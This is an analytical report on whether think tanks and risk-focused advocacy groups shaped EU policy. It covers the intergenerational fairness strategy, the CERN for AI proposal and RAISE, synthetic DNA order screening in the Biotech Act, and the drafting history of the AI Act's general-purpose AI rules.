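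Meanwhile, the ZOE Institute, a German think tank, had set out what the new vice-president should do in the first 100 days, the first year and the full term, in *A proposal for An Executive Vice-President for Future Generations & Foresight* (Dirth, Miller and colleagues, 2024). The plan included a private office of experts with at least one member under 30, a network of foresight specialists across the Commission, binding targets in the EU's yearly review of national economic policies, and a channel for citizens' complaints about harm to future generations. The institute updated the text in July, after von der Leyen's announcement, so that edition can't have caused the announcement, but it could still have influenced what the job became.

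It had little visible effect on the post's rank or remit. Von der Leyen made it an ordinary commissioner's post, combined it with youth, culture and sport, and gave it to Glenn Micallef of Malta, the youngest commissioner. She instructed him to make sure that today's decisions do not harm future generations and to prepare a strategy on intergenerational fairness.

Parliament questions every candidate commissioner before it approves a new Commission, which gave the campaign another opening. In October 2024 Pereira hosted an event in Parliament where the coalition presented questions for Micallef's hearing, including some on the legal status of future generations and on testing laws for their effects, according to The Good Lobby (2024). This tactic is sensible and takes little effort, since a candidate who needs Members' approval is more likely to make promises than a commissioner already in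 office.

### What the 2026 strategy delivered

Micallef's strategy appeared on 5 March 2026. According to *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy*, an assessment by the Jesuit centre JESC, the coalition had made detailed proposals and been in contact with his cabinet throughout. A panel of 150 randomly chosen citizens had also produced 24 recommendations. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local government in the EU, had called for the joint declaration.

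The actions in the European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) are mostly small. The Commission will publish guidance on long-term policymaking for national administrations, compile an Intergenerational Fairness Index, support an AI-based "Futures Balance Tool" for considering the consequences of policies, and report on progress in early 2028. It will also continue to use its Youth Check to assess how its main initiatives affect young people.

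| Demand | Position when the strategy appeared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner for Future Generations, with the rank of vice-president and special powers | A commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport, without that rank or those powers | Partly met |
| Test of all proposals for their effect on future generations | Youth Check on the main initiatives; Futures Balance Tool in development | Unmet |
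| Declaration by the three institutions on the rights of future generations | A strategy by the Commission alone, which does not treat future generations as having rights | Unmet |

The coalition achieved something in the area where von der Leyen could act alone and with little difficulty. A compulsory test would have given every Commission department more work while the Commission was trying to simplify its rules, and a joint declaration needed the agreement of national governments. Members of Parliament could endorse both demands but did not have the power to put either into effect.

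The campaigners themselves had criticisms of the strategy. The Jesuit centre welcomed it as a milestone but complained that the Commission had never defined intergenerational fairness, although the coalition had offered a legal definition. The Good Lobby, the other coordinator, found mostly familiar tools in the strategy and regretted that the Commission had not dealt with the coming revision of the Better Regulation Guidelines (*Europe's first intergenerational fairness strategy falls short on action*, 2026). The Jesuit centre considered that revision the most important near-term test, because it could still have brought in the assessment the coalition wanted.

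The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, a German organisation that had no leading role in the coalition, came to a similar view. Its paper *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) points out that the strategy has no legal force, though documents like this often lead to new laws and programmes. It also notes that the Commission left out the independent, two-chamber Council for Intergenerational Fairness that the citizens' panel had asked for.

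The Commission did promise one thing the foundation had wanted for years, which was to raise awareness around 16 November "as a day marking Intergenerational Fairness". The foundation had invented this day, so it is hard to see how the date could have got into the strategy without its work. Although this was the least important request anyone made, it is some of the most convincing evidence of influence in the campaign.

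### What did risk-focused groups add?

None of the organisations that led the campaign was EA-linked, and their priorities differed from those of most longtermists. The coalition used the term "existential risks" for climate change, the loss of species, pollution, digital transformation, ageing societies and the decline of democracy. The manifesto did not single out AI or biotechnology. It also counted today's children and young people as future generations.

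This broad definition helped to win allies, but it also made it easy for the Commission to concentrate on people who are already alive. Much of the strategy is about housing, jobs, pensions, loneliness and gaps between regions. These are real problems of fairness between the young and the old, but people who worry about human extinction are mostly thinking of the generations it would prevent from being born. A Youth Check does nothing for those generations. The Commission does mention people not yet born, but few of its actions are specifically for them.

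The Centre for Future Generations tried to make technology a much bigger part of the discussion. Its *Submission to the EU Intergenerational Fairness Strategy* supported compulsory intergenerational impact assessments for policies on technology, climate and the economy. It added a condition that the coalition had not stressed, which was that officials should also count what future people would lose if Europe held back a useful technology. This would make the assessments fairer but harder to carry out, because officials would have to estimate two sets of distant effects instead of one.

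Its most distinctive idea was differential technology development, or speeding up technologies that make people safer before those that increase the danger. The Centre wanted faster work on epidemic defences, climate adaptation and open AI safety research. It wanted rules in place before companies sold brain-reading devices to consumers or anyone used solar radiation modification on a large scale. It recommended developing safeguards for advanced AI and biotechnology alongside the technologies themselves. It also asked for plans for worst-case climate scenarios, public funding for research on solar radiation modification, and a European research body for trustworthy AI.

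Hardly any of this reached the strategy. The Commission's passage on AI is about education, work and democratic participation, and how technology can widen opportunities for all generations. The Centre had encouraged the Commission to keep teaching its own staff to think about the future, and the strategy does promise to help national administrations with such training. But this is weak evidence that the Centre influenced the strategy, because the Commission was already training its own staff.

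In *Europe is finally thinking about the future*, the Centre for Future Generations praised Micallef and the citizens' panel but criticised the Commission for treating new technologies almost entirely as economic opportunities and saying little about who should govern them. The Centre also credited the strategy with getting 27 countries to agree, which was too generous because the strategy was a Commission document that no national government had to approve.

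The Centre saw three openings for further work. The Commission had asked its ethics advisers for recommendations on AI and "fair digital futures", the Futures Balance Tool was still being designed, and the 2028 progress report would be a chance to ask what had changed. The ethics advisers look the most promising, because they have already shown an interest in AI safety. The tool may matter less than the Centre hopes, because officials can ignore its results and modelling unlikely catastrophes will require the same disputed probabilities as an ordinary impact assessment.

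The risk-focused contribution to this campaign came late and had little effect on the outcome. The Centre might have achieved more by persuading the coalition to include technology in its original demands, because by 2025 the Commission had already decided on the post, its title and most of its subject. But the coalition might have refused, or some of the Members might then not have signed.

### A resolution modelled on a nuclear treaty

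Parliament can also adopt resolutions on subjects it chooses. They don't bind the Commission or the national governments, so Members can agree to far bolder wording than they would accept in a law. In November 2026, Members called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security and society, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation and with the EU in a leading role. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times.

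That is about two-thirds of the votes cast and more than half of all Members, but it does not show how many of them supported the treaty, because they were voting on the whole text and most of it was about other things. The text also covered AI in elections and public administration, human oversight of AI in the EU's own institutions, a preference for European technology, new rights to algorithmic transparency and to one's own likeness, and an "AI observatory" inside Parliament. A Member could have voted for these measures without considering the treaty. Turkey's public broadcaster also reported that Members did not want safeguards to hold back innovation or competitiveness (TRT Haber, *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*).

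Part of the clause's history is on record. The resolution began as a report by the constitutional affairs committee, with Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek member of the European People's Party, as rapporteur. In the European Parliament's *Invitation to the Inter-parliamentary Committee Meeting*, the committee's chair, Sven Simon, asked national parliaments what they thought of a United Nations treaty on AI, but did not mention nuclear weapons. Kefalogiannis presented his draft at that meeting on 14 April, according to the European Parliament's *Interparliamentary Committee Meeting on the institutional aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The civil liberties committee gave its views in the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs* (2026), dated 24 June.

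The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation was already in the text when the constitutional affairs committee voted in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Taralej, so the full Parliament did not add it at the last minute. The idea of a treaty was on the committee's agenda by the spring, but it is not known who first compared it to the nuclear one. The contents page of Kefalogiannis's draft, *Θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στο πλαίσιο της ευρωπαϊκής ολοκλήρωσης* (2026), lists no annex of outside input like the one in Benifei's report.

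Risk-focused groups like the comparison, but its use doesn't show that they supplied it. It had been common since 2023, when OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a Member or an assistant could have picked it up from a newspaper. Crediting a particular group would require a dated draft, an amendment with the group's wording or a Member willing to say where the sentence came from.

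The clause may still be useful to those groups. They can quote it to a commissioner, and a Member who supported it will find it harder to dismiss the idea later. But it can't start treaty negotiations. The Commission would normally have to recommend a treaty and the Council would have to authorise the talks, and the ministers who discussed AI safety on 1 December still disagreed widely about what they wanted.

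## Have think-tank proposals become EU policy?

Members of Parliament can amend a law, but a think tank that wants a new institution or legal duty usually tries to reach Commission officials before they start writing. Risk-focused groups supported a large public laboratory for AI and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and both ideas have since appeared in Commission documents.

### How a paper reaches the Commission

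The Centre for Future Generations used most of the usual methods in its campaign for a "CERN for AI". One of these methods is to time papers around the Commission's planning. Each autumn the Commission publishes a work programme of what it intends to propose in the coming year, and at the start of a five-year term the president gives every commissioner written instructions. Publishing a paper before either document is written might get a line added to it, and publishing afterwards can still influence how a line is interpreted.

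Von der Leyen promised something like a CERN for AI in July 2024. The Centre, then called the International Center for Future Generations, published its design for the project later that year, before the new commissioners took office. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, it told two incoming vice-presidents, Stéphane Séjourné and Henna Virkkunen, that the project could help them meet the goals of their portfolios.

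The Centre then asked EU institutions, national governments, companies and civil society groups what they still wanted to know. It sorted their questions into seven groups and answered them in a second paper, *Building CERN for AI*. One question was how the EU could legally set up such a laboratory. The Centre commissioned a legal study from The Good Lobby, which had also helped coordinate the future generations campaign. The study favoured a joint undertaking, a form of research partnership that the EU treaties already allow. Studies like this remove a practical obstacle, because officials who like an idea still need a legal basis for it.

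The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) thanks Eva Maydell, a member of the European People's Party, among others, for input or feedback. The Centre also answered the Commission's call for evidence on AI in science, presenting its proposed laboratory as the solution to Europe's lack of trustworthy AI (Centre for Future Generations).

Much of a think tank's work happens in private. Its researchers brief officials while a draft is still circulating inside the Commission, and it holds events where officials can try out an idea without committing the Commission to it. Researchers and officials also change jobs, so the official drafting a text may be a researcher's former colleague.

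These methods can make a think tank look more influential than it is. A good think tank studies the Commission's plans and writes about subjects where it expects action, so policy will often follow its papers even if no official reads them. Judging influence fairly requires checking whether the proposal came before the policy, how closely the texts match, who else wanted the same thing, and what officials say. This evidence may show that the group influenced the policy, or only that it contributed, meaning that its work was one of several causes and the outcome might have been the same without it. If the evidence shows neither, the group and the Commission merely agreed.

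### The laboratory the Centre wanted

Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argued in *CERN for AI*, the Centre's first paper, that making advanced AI safe and reliable is an unsolved scientific problem, and that Europe can't count on foreign companies or regulation to solve it. They thought companies were mostly copying one another because unusual approaches are more likely to fail. They proposed a public laboratory that could take that risk. It would run three to ten research programmes, perhaps including work on systems that provably stay within set limits and on how models work internally. It could also train large models like those already on the market, to earn money and gain experience.

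The Centre put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, with a detailed estimate of €31.5 billion. Of that, €13 billion would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. Juijn and colleagues wanted one main research centre and no more than five computing sites, because chips have to exchange data very quickly when they train a large model together. They expected governments to want a site in every country and warned that this would waste the money.

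People who worry about existential risk might object that another leading laboratory would add to the race. The Centre wanted the laboratory to eventually be able to extend the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems, and relied on a board of member countries and two panels of independent experts to keep it to its mission. But the Centre also promised that the laboratory would improve Europe's competitiveness and security from the first day, and a board that had spent €30 billion would be under pressure to produce something companies could sell.

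### Who thought of it first?

European AI researchers were asking for a CERN for AI before the Centre existed. CLAIRE, a network of these researchers, says in *CERN for AI* that the idea has been central to its plans since 2018. In December of that year, *Times Higher Education* reported that around 1,400 AI experts supported the network and that it hoped for a central laboratory on a similar scale to CERN, according to CLAIRE's *Media Coverage*.

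The Commission's scientific advisers made a related proposal in March 2024, after two commissioners requested their advice. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors (2024), in *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU*, recommended a "European AI in science council" and a publicly funded institute, distributed across Europe, that would help researchers in all fields use AI.

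Four months later, von der Leyen promised a "European AI Research Council" that would pool Europe's resources as CERN does. The name was much like the advisers', and CLAIRE had been making the CERN comparison for six years. The Centre's first paper came later and quotes her promise on its opening pages, so it can't have prompted it.

The Centre acknowledged that others had proposed a CERN for AI, but complained that they had focused too narrowly on the use of AI in science and universities. This was a fair description of the advisers' institute but less fair to CLAIRE, which also wanted publicly owned computing infrastructure and research on AI itself.

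### What the Commission built

In 2025 the European Commission said that the promised council would take the form of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. It published the details in October in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025). RAISE is a "virtual institute" with no central laboratory. It brings together networks of researchers and is supposed to give them better access to computing power, data and money.

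| | Centre for Future Generations (2024) | Chief scientific advisers (2024) | RAISE (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Invent trustworthy AI and build competitive models | Help researchers in every field use AI | Help researchers use AI and advance AI itself |
| Form | One research centre and up to five computing sites | Distributed institute, with a separate council | Virtual institute made up of networks |
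| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | Flexible, dedicated funding | €108 million for a pilot and up to €600 million for access to computing |
| Role of safety | Core mission | Tools for monitoring and reporting misuse, among many other measures | One aim among several |

The two sums for RAISE come to at most €708 million, about 2% of the Centre's estimate. According to ERA Portal Austria (2025), the Commission also planned to double yearly spending on AI in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to more than €3 billion, and to expand RAISE in the next EU budget. These plans would still fall far short of a single laboratory with €30 billion. The computing centres that von der Leyen announced in November 2026 are to get about that much, but the Centre wanted the money to fund a research institute as well as the machines.

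The strategy says that RAISE will support AI that is safe, explainable and in line with human rights, and that basic research should address the technology's limitations. It also plans a hub for evaluating the AI models that scientists use. But the examples it describes at length are about new materials and biotechnology. Safety researchers could apply for some of the pilot's money, but they would have to compete with chemists for it, and the money also has to cover doctoral training and automated laboratories.

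The Commission launched the pilot in Copenhagen in November 2025, and with it a new forum for coordinating with national governments (European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*). By October 2026 RAISE had three online platforms and a scheme for companies and foundations to pledge help. The first to pledge included Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, the drug company Sanofi and the publisher Elsevier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Mistral and the physics laboratory CERN announced that they would build a large AI model for physics.

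The pledges are useful but small. Google offered up to 200 researchers access to its models and a shared $3 million in computing credits (The News International, *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models*). Frontiers, a scientific publisher, promised to prepare 1,000 research datasets for use with AI and to give 100 grants, which it valued at more than €1.6 million in total (*Frontiers pledges €1.6 million worth of support to make Horizon Europe research* (2026)). The Centre had wanted a European laboratory so that Europe would depend less on foreign companies, but RAISE now gives European scientists another way to use Google's models.

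### Does RAISE owe anything to the Centre?

In its submission on intergenerational fairness, the Centre for Future Generations described its CERN for AI proposal as "now being developed by the Commission as the RAISE initiative". Virkkunen encouraged such claims by calling the strategy a step towards a CERN for AI. The news site Science|Business reported in *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* that the Commission meant to keep von der Leyen's promise through RAISE. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece on the same site, accused the Commission of borrowing the term and diluting it.

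The Centre was unhappy with the result. The day after the strategy came out, its director for advanced AI, Max Reddel, said that the Commission was trying to do too many things at once (Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma*). He gave it three options: provide computing power for academics, fund ambitious projects run by outside teams, or build a true frontier laboratory with its own staff. In the submission that claimed RAISE as its own proposal, the Centre also warned that RAISE's design could spread effort too thin, and asked for it to become a frontier laboratory for trustworthy AI. The request suggests that the Commission was not following the Centre's design.

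The Commission says its strategy drew on the recommendations of its scientific advisers. RAISE is also much closer to the institute they proposed than to the Centre's proposal. Like that institute, it is distributed, serves all the sciences and relies on existing European supercomputers. Of the earlier proposals, RAISE most resembles the kind that the Centre had called too narrow.

The best argument that the Centre had influence concerns the other half of RAISE, which is meant to advance AI itself and includes a network of "Frontier AI Labs". The Commission had asked its advisers only about the use of AI in science, so this part probably came from somewhere else. The Centre published its blueprint early in 2025, a few months before the Commission announced RAISE, and was in contact with EU institutions at the time. It could have contributed, but CLAIRE had wanted the same thing for years.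 On this evidence, the Centre and the Commission agreed on a slogan and some general aims. Judged by preference attainment, the Centre did badly, since it did not get the central laboratory, the budget or the priority for safety that set its proposal apart.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends, and deliver it by post. Nearly all customers want it for legitimate research, but someone could use it to build a virus. In 2017 Canadian scientists disclosed that they had recreated horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from fragments made by a German company. The project cost around $100,000.

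Screening is meant to catch a dangerous order before the company makes it. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If part of the order resembles one of these more closely than it resembles anything harmless, a biologist reviews it, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless ones. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the sequence. It can then fill the order, ask for more information or refuse.

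One difficulty is deciding how short a fragment to check. If a rule covers only fragments of at least 200 letters, a customer can order a forbidden gene in 100-letter pieces and join them in the laboratory. Lowering the limit to 50 letters would catch those pieces but also cause more false alarms, since a short sequence is more likely to match something by chance. A customer can also split an order between companies that don't share information about their orders. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could rewrite the genes for toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The updated software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

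When the Commission proposed the Biotech Act on 16 December 2025, no general EU law required companies to screen orders for "biotechnology products of concern", keep records or report to the authorities. The draft would require all three, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. These duties are a small part of the draft. Its main aim is to make Europe's health biotechnology industry more competitive through simpler procedures, easier access to finance and more manufacturing, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *European biotech act* (2026).

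### Who wanted screening?

Biosecurity groups had asked for compulsory screening well before the Commission proposed it. The best known is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that also works on biological weapons. It helped set up IBBIS, an organisation in Geneva that offers companies free screening software. The initiative's biosecurity work has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers another free screening system.

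Advocates asked the EU to require every company selling synthetic DNA in Europe to check its orders, and to set common standards for checking customers. They pointed out that the EU already strictly controlled high-risk chemicals, while people could buy potentially dangerous biological materials online without proper checks. This is a good argument to put to an official because it presents a new duty as an extension of an existing one and doesn't depend on how likely an engineered pandemic is.

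The Centre for Future Generations also worked on biosecurity, but its late-2025 submission emphasised measures other than screening DNA orders. Its short list of technologies to support included early outbreak detection through genetic sequencing, adaptable medical countermeasures and ways to block transmission. In the summary of its recommendations, the Centre called for "security-by-design oversight" of shared biotechnology infrastructure, which is much less specific than a duty to screen orders.

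The draft matches the industry's own practice as closely as it matches what the advocates wanted. Since 2009, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which includes many of the largest suppliers, have agreed to screen sequences and customers and to keep records. Screening costs money, and competitors that don't screen can charge less and deliver faster. A compulsory rule removes that advantage, so companies that screen had a commercial reason to want one.

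The United States had also given the EU a detailed model to copy. In 2024 the government announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened their orders. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline, which gave the EU less reason to assume that American rules would solve the problem.

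The Covid-19 pandemic had made the subject more important in Brussels as well. The European Commission had set up a department for health emergencies, with a budget of around €1 billion a year, and its scientific advisers had listed the development of biological weapons among the possible misuses of AI. Two months before it proposed the Biotech Act, the Commission noted in its AI in science strategy that biological AI models were becoming more capable and needed special measures against misuse.

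The Commission justified the screening rules partly on commercial grounds. It argued that some countries had no rules and others had conflicting ones, which raised companies' costs, made competition unfair and weakened protection. Unequal national rules are a standard justification for an EU law, so officials might have given this reason no matter who had persuaded them. Still, their reasoning is closer to the companies' argument than to a warning about human extinction.

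In *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, several current and former Commission staff who identify with effective altruism called the EU the first major jurisdiction to propose compulsory screening. That is right if one counts only proposals by governments, since members of the US Congress had introduced a bill in 2023. The staff didn't credit any outside group, but they were trying to persuade readers to join the institutions instead of advocating from outside, so they had little reason to advertise a success for lobbyists.

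Biosecurity specialists collectively probably contributed to the proposal. They and the industry had already worked out how to do the screening and developed software for it, so the Commission could make it compulsory without first inventing a system. Risk-focused groups and their funders supported some of that work. But the evidence shows only that any single group agreed with the Commission, not that it influenced the proposal, because companies and the American government had already adopted the same basic method.

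A particular group's influence would be easier to find in the technical details. Companies have reason to resist a very low minimum length for screening, because their staff have to investigate the false alarms, while security advocates want to keep short fragments from escaping screening. The two sides could also disagree over who pays for customer checks, or how often companies must test their software against disguised sequences.

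In April 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed the Act as legislation in progress. Parliament and the Council can change or remove the screening rules, and a law of this size often takes more than 18 months to negotiate.

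## How did rules on general-purpose AI get into the AI Act?

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI are the most important thing that risk-focused groups have asked the EU for and at least partly got. The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained nothing on the subject, but the 2024 law has a chapter on it. Most of the drafts in between are public, so readers can check what each side had asked for by the time a new rule appeared.

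| Date | Text | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Not mentioned |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council | Named, and exempt |
| May 2022 | French draft in the Council | Covered if it might serve a high-risk use |
| December 2022 | Council position, under the Czech presidency | Covered, but the Commission would set the duties later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for "foundation models" in the law itself |
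| November 2023 | Spanish compromise draft | Light duties for all models, more for those above 10^26 training operations |
| 2024 | Final Act | Similar structure, with the line at 10^25 |

### A law about uses

The Commission's proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose, so software for choosing between job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A large language model doesn't fit this scheme, because the same model can write advertisements, answer medical questions or rank job applicants. If a developer sold a model without naming a high-risk use, and a small company turned it into a recruitment tool, all the duties would have fallen on the small company, even though it could not inspect the model's training data. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared the later efforts to fit such systems into the law to forcing a square peg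 into a round hole.

At first the Commission thought the law didn't need to define general-purpose AI because it regulated only high-risk uses, according to Council minutes described in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), an investigation for Corporate Europe Observatory.

The Future of Life Institute arrived in Brussels as this debate was starting. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, joined in May 2021, and Risto Uuk, who had done AI research for the Commission, followed two months later. The team had three members and help from the law firm Dentons, according to the Croatian site Net.hr's retelling of a Politico article about the institute.

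On 4 August 2021 the institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), which asked the EU to assess the risks of a whole AI system instead of classifying the system by one use. Eryk (2021) explained in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* that the Commission's proposal would regulate an AI that graded students but ignore the same AI when it recommended biased teaching materials. The paper also discussed GPT-3, which tended to associate Muslims with violence and was a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. Researchers from Cambridge, including the future chair of the AI Act's scientific panel, made their own submission that month (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*). Risk-focused groups had therefore started work on the Act more than a year before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022.

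### The first Council text did the opposite

In October 2021 Slovenia, which held the Council presidency, asked the other governments for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 replied. Belgium pointed out that companies can repurpose AI systems for many uses (Council of the EU, 2021).

The Slovenian presidency explained its first draft in a progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It reasoned that a developer might have little or no influence over what happened after another company built its general-purpose system into a product, so the draft made whoever gave the system its purpose responsible for it. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) records that, under the text of 29 November, selling a general-purpose system would not in itself "trigger any of the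 requirements" of the law.

ChatGPT therefore can't be the reason the Council took up the subject, because the Council did so a year before ChatGPT came out. But this draft wasn't a success for the Future of Life Institute either, since it exempted what the institute wanted to regulate. It was much closer to what Google would soon ask for. It did give the subject a name and its own article, so anyone who disagreed now had a specific text to amend.

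### France changes sides

The institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) included a draft definition and three new draft articles, numbered 4a to 4c. Developers of general-purpose systems would have to meet the high-risk requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse and have an outside body check their systems before sale.

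On 13 May the French presidency deleted the Slovenian exemption and proposed three articles of its own, also numbered 4a to 4c. The articles applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported this in its newsletter under the headline "France backs major FLI position" (Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*).

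The resemblance between the two texts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute may have taken its numbering from French plans it had heard about. The institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, published in May 2022, mentions that the French presidency was considering moving the Slovenian article to 4a.

The definition is also doubtful evidence. A newsletter article, *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, attributes to the French delegation a definition that matches the institute's almost word for word. But most of those words were already in the Slovenian draft. The institute added that such systems have "multiple intended and unintended purposes", whereas the French explanatory text published by Open Future uses the phrase "a plurality of contexts". The article may have misattributed the institute's definition to the French delegation.

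The French draft also left out the outside checks and let developers assess themselves. It justified the new duties as a way to share responsibilities fairly along the supply chain, a concern several governments had raised the previous autumn. The institute had made a similar argument about small firms, but credited it to ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. It also acknowledged that Axel Voss, a German member of the European People's Party, had already suggested a version of its proposal in a draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee.

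The institute's best-documented activity that spring was aimed at people other than French officials. Shortly before the French draft appeared, it held a workshop for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards, a law professor working with the Ada Lovelace Institute. *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022), its article with the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, came out more than two weeks after the draft. Neither shows that the institute persuaded French officials. It may have reached them in private, but in its newsletter the institute said only that France agreed with it.

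### Google and Microsoft respond

In April 2022, Google sponsored a Politico conference that Voss and the rapporteur Brando Benifei attended. Google vice-president Marian Croak argued there that companies adapting a model to a high-risk use should be the ones to comply. In July, Google complained to the Commission that the French draft "completely shifts the burden" to developers and that some of its requirements were difficult or impossible to meet.

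These documents, which Schyns obtained through freedom of information requests, show a broad campaign that autumn. Microsoft told the Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. BSA, a software lobby that Microsoft helped create, organised a letter against the French proposals and asked small companies to sign it. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign, because the duties would fall on them if the big developers avoided them. In September the US government made several of the same points as the companies in a paper it sent to the Czech presidency.

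When the governments discussed the French draft on 17 May, some welcomed it, while others wanted to leave general-purpose AI out of the law. The Council's position of 6 December kept general-purpose AI in but asked the Commission to work out the duties later, after a consultation and an impact assessment. That would have taken at least a year and a half. Schyns considered the delay a victory for the technology companies. But they did not get their main demand, because Microsoft had wanted no section on general-purpose AI at all.

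### What Politico reported

On 24 November 2022, Politico published a profile of the institute that credited it with influencing some of the most disputed parts of the Act. The claim that Google and Microsoft had ended up on the losing side was premature, because less than two weeks later the Council adopted its position, which put off the decision that mattered most to them.

The most useful account came from Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser on digital policy. According to NEWS.am, he called the institute's staff "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise, though he thought them sometimes a bit too worried about technology. Zenner worked on the text and had no obvious reason to flatter the institute, so his comments are good evidence that it had access and that a well-placed adviser took it seriously. But he didn't credit it with any rule. Voss had proposed early on that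 the Act cover general-purpose AI, and the article doesn't say whether the institute influenced that proposal.

Brakel told Politico that one argument had resonated with centre-right Members he had recently met. The argument, which did not involve extinction, was that general-purpose systems came mostly from the United States and China and could harm European innovation unless their makers had to follow some rules.

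The profile also named effective altruism as the "controversial ideology" behind the institute. Uuk and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, were sympathetic to it. Brakel and the third member of the Brussels team, Claudia Prettner, did not call themselves effective altruists, and Brakel said that the institute and the movement were two different things. This is evidence that some of the institute's staff were linked to the movement in 2022, but not that the institute as a whole was.

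### Parliament before and after ChatGPT

Members of Parliament were also arguing about general-purpose AI before ChatGPT. By June 2022 they had tabled thousands of amendments to the Act, which Schyns compared by political group:

- The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with undetermined uses as high-risk.
- The European People's Party wanted a limited assessment that covered risk management, data, transparency and security.
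- The liberals in Renew wanted the original developers to meet only the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- The conservative ECR group wanted no duties unless someone put the system to a high-risk use.

The institute's draft was stricter than Renew's and in most respects milder than the Greens', so any compromise between the groups was likely to include something the institute had asked for.

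The institute also did only a small part of the lobbying. By mid-January 2023, Members had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI with 551 lobbyists. Google had 28, the consumer organisation BEUC 18 and Microsoft 14. The institute was not in the top ten, so it had at most nine meetings. These figures leave out many meetings, because most Members didn't have to report theirs and assistants never did. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants, and the institute's workshop suggests it knew this.

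As late as February 2023, Schyns thought that Parliament might follow the Council and postpone the question. Four months later, Parliament voted for detailed rules on foundation models, its term for models that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, test their models and register them in an EU database.

ChatGPT is the most obvious explanation for the change. It had become one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever, and Members could try it themselves. But the Future of Life Institute also had its biggest public success in March 2023, when it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In April, 12 Members working on the Act, including both rapporteurs and Voss, replied with their own letter. They found parts of the institute's letter alarmist but agreed with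 its core message. They promised rules for very powerful AI in the Act and called for an international summit.

This is the best evidence that the institute affected the people writing the law, because they named its letter and said what they would do. But they had been negotiating rules on general-purpose AI for months, and may mainly have used the letter as an occasion to announce what they already intended.

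Groups that disliked the institute wanted similar rules. Timnit Gebru, the former Google researcher, had told Politico that the institute's billionaire backers should make people suspicious. That spring, she was among the leaders of a statement arguing that the EU must not exempt general-purpose AI, which had more than 50 signatories, including the AI Now Institute, Mozilla staff and other researchers (AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*). Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* had argued for dividing responsibilities between the developers and users of such systems.

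The institute also justified its published amendments by pointing to present harms, such as bias, suicide advice and costs to small firms. That was probably good lobbying, but it makes the institute's influence harder to trace, because a Member who repeated those arguments could have heard them from any of these groups.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the national capitals

Parliament's vote shifted the lobbying to national governments, where small organisations in Brussels are at a disadvantage. A lobbyist can reach the Council through ministries in 27 capitals, and the Council's diplomats don't have to declare their meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory has found that business lobbies outnumber trade unions and non-governmental organisations 13 to one there. A company, unlike a think tank, can also offer its government a national champion with jobs and investors.

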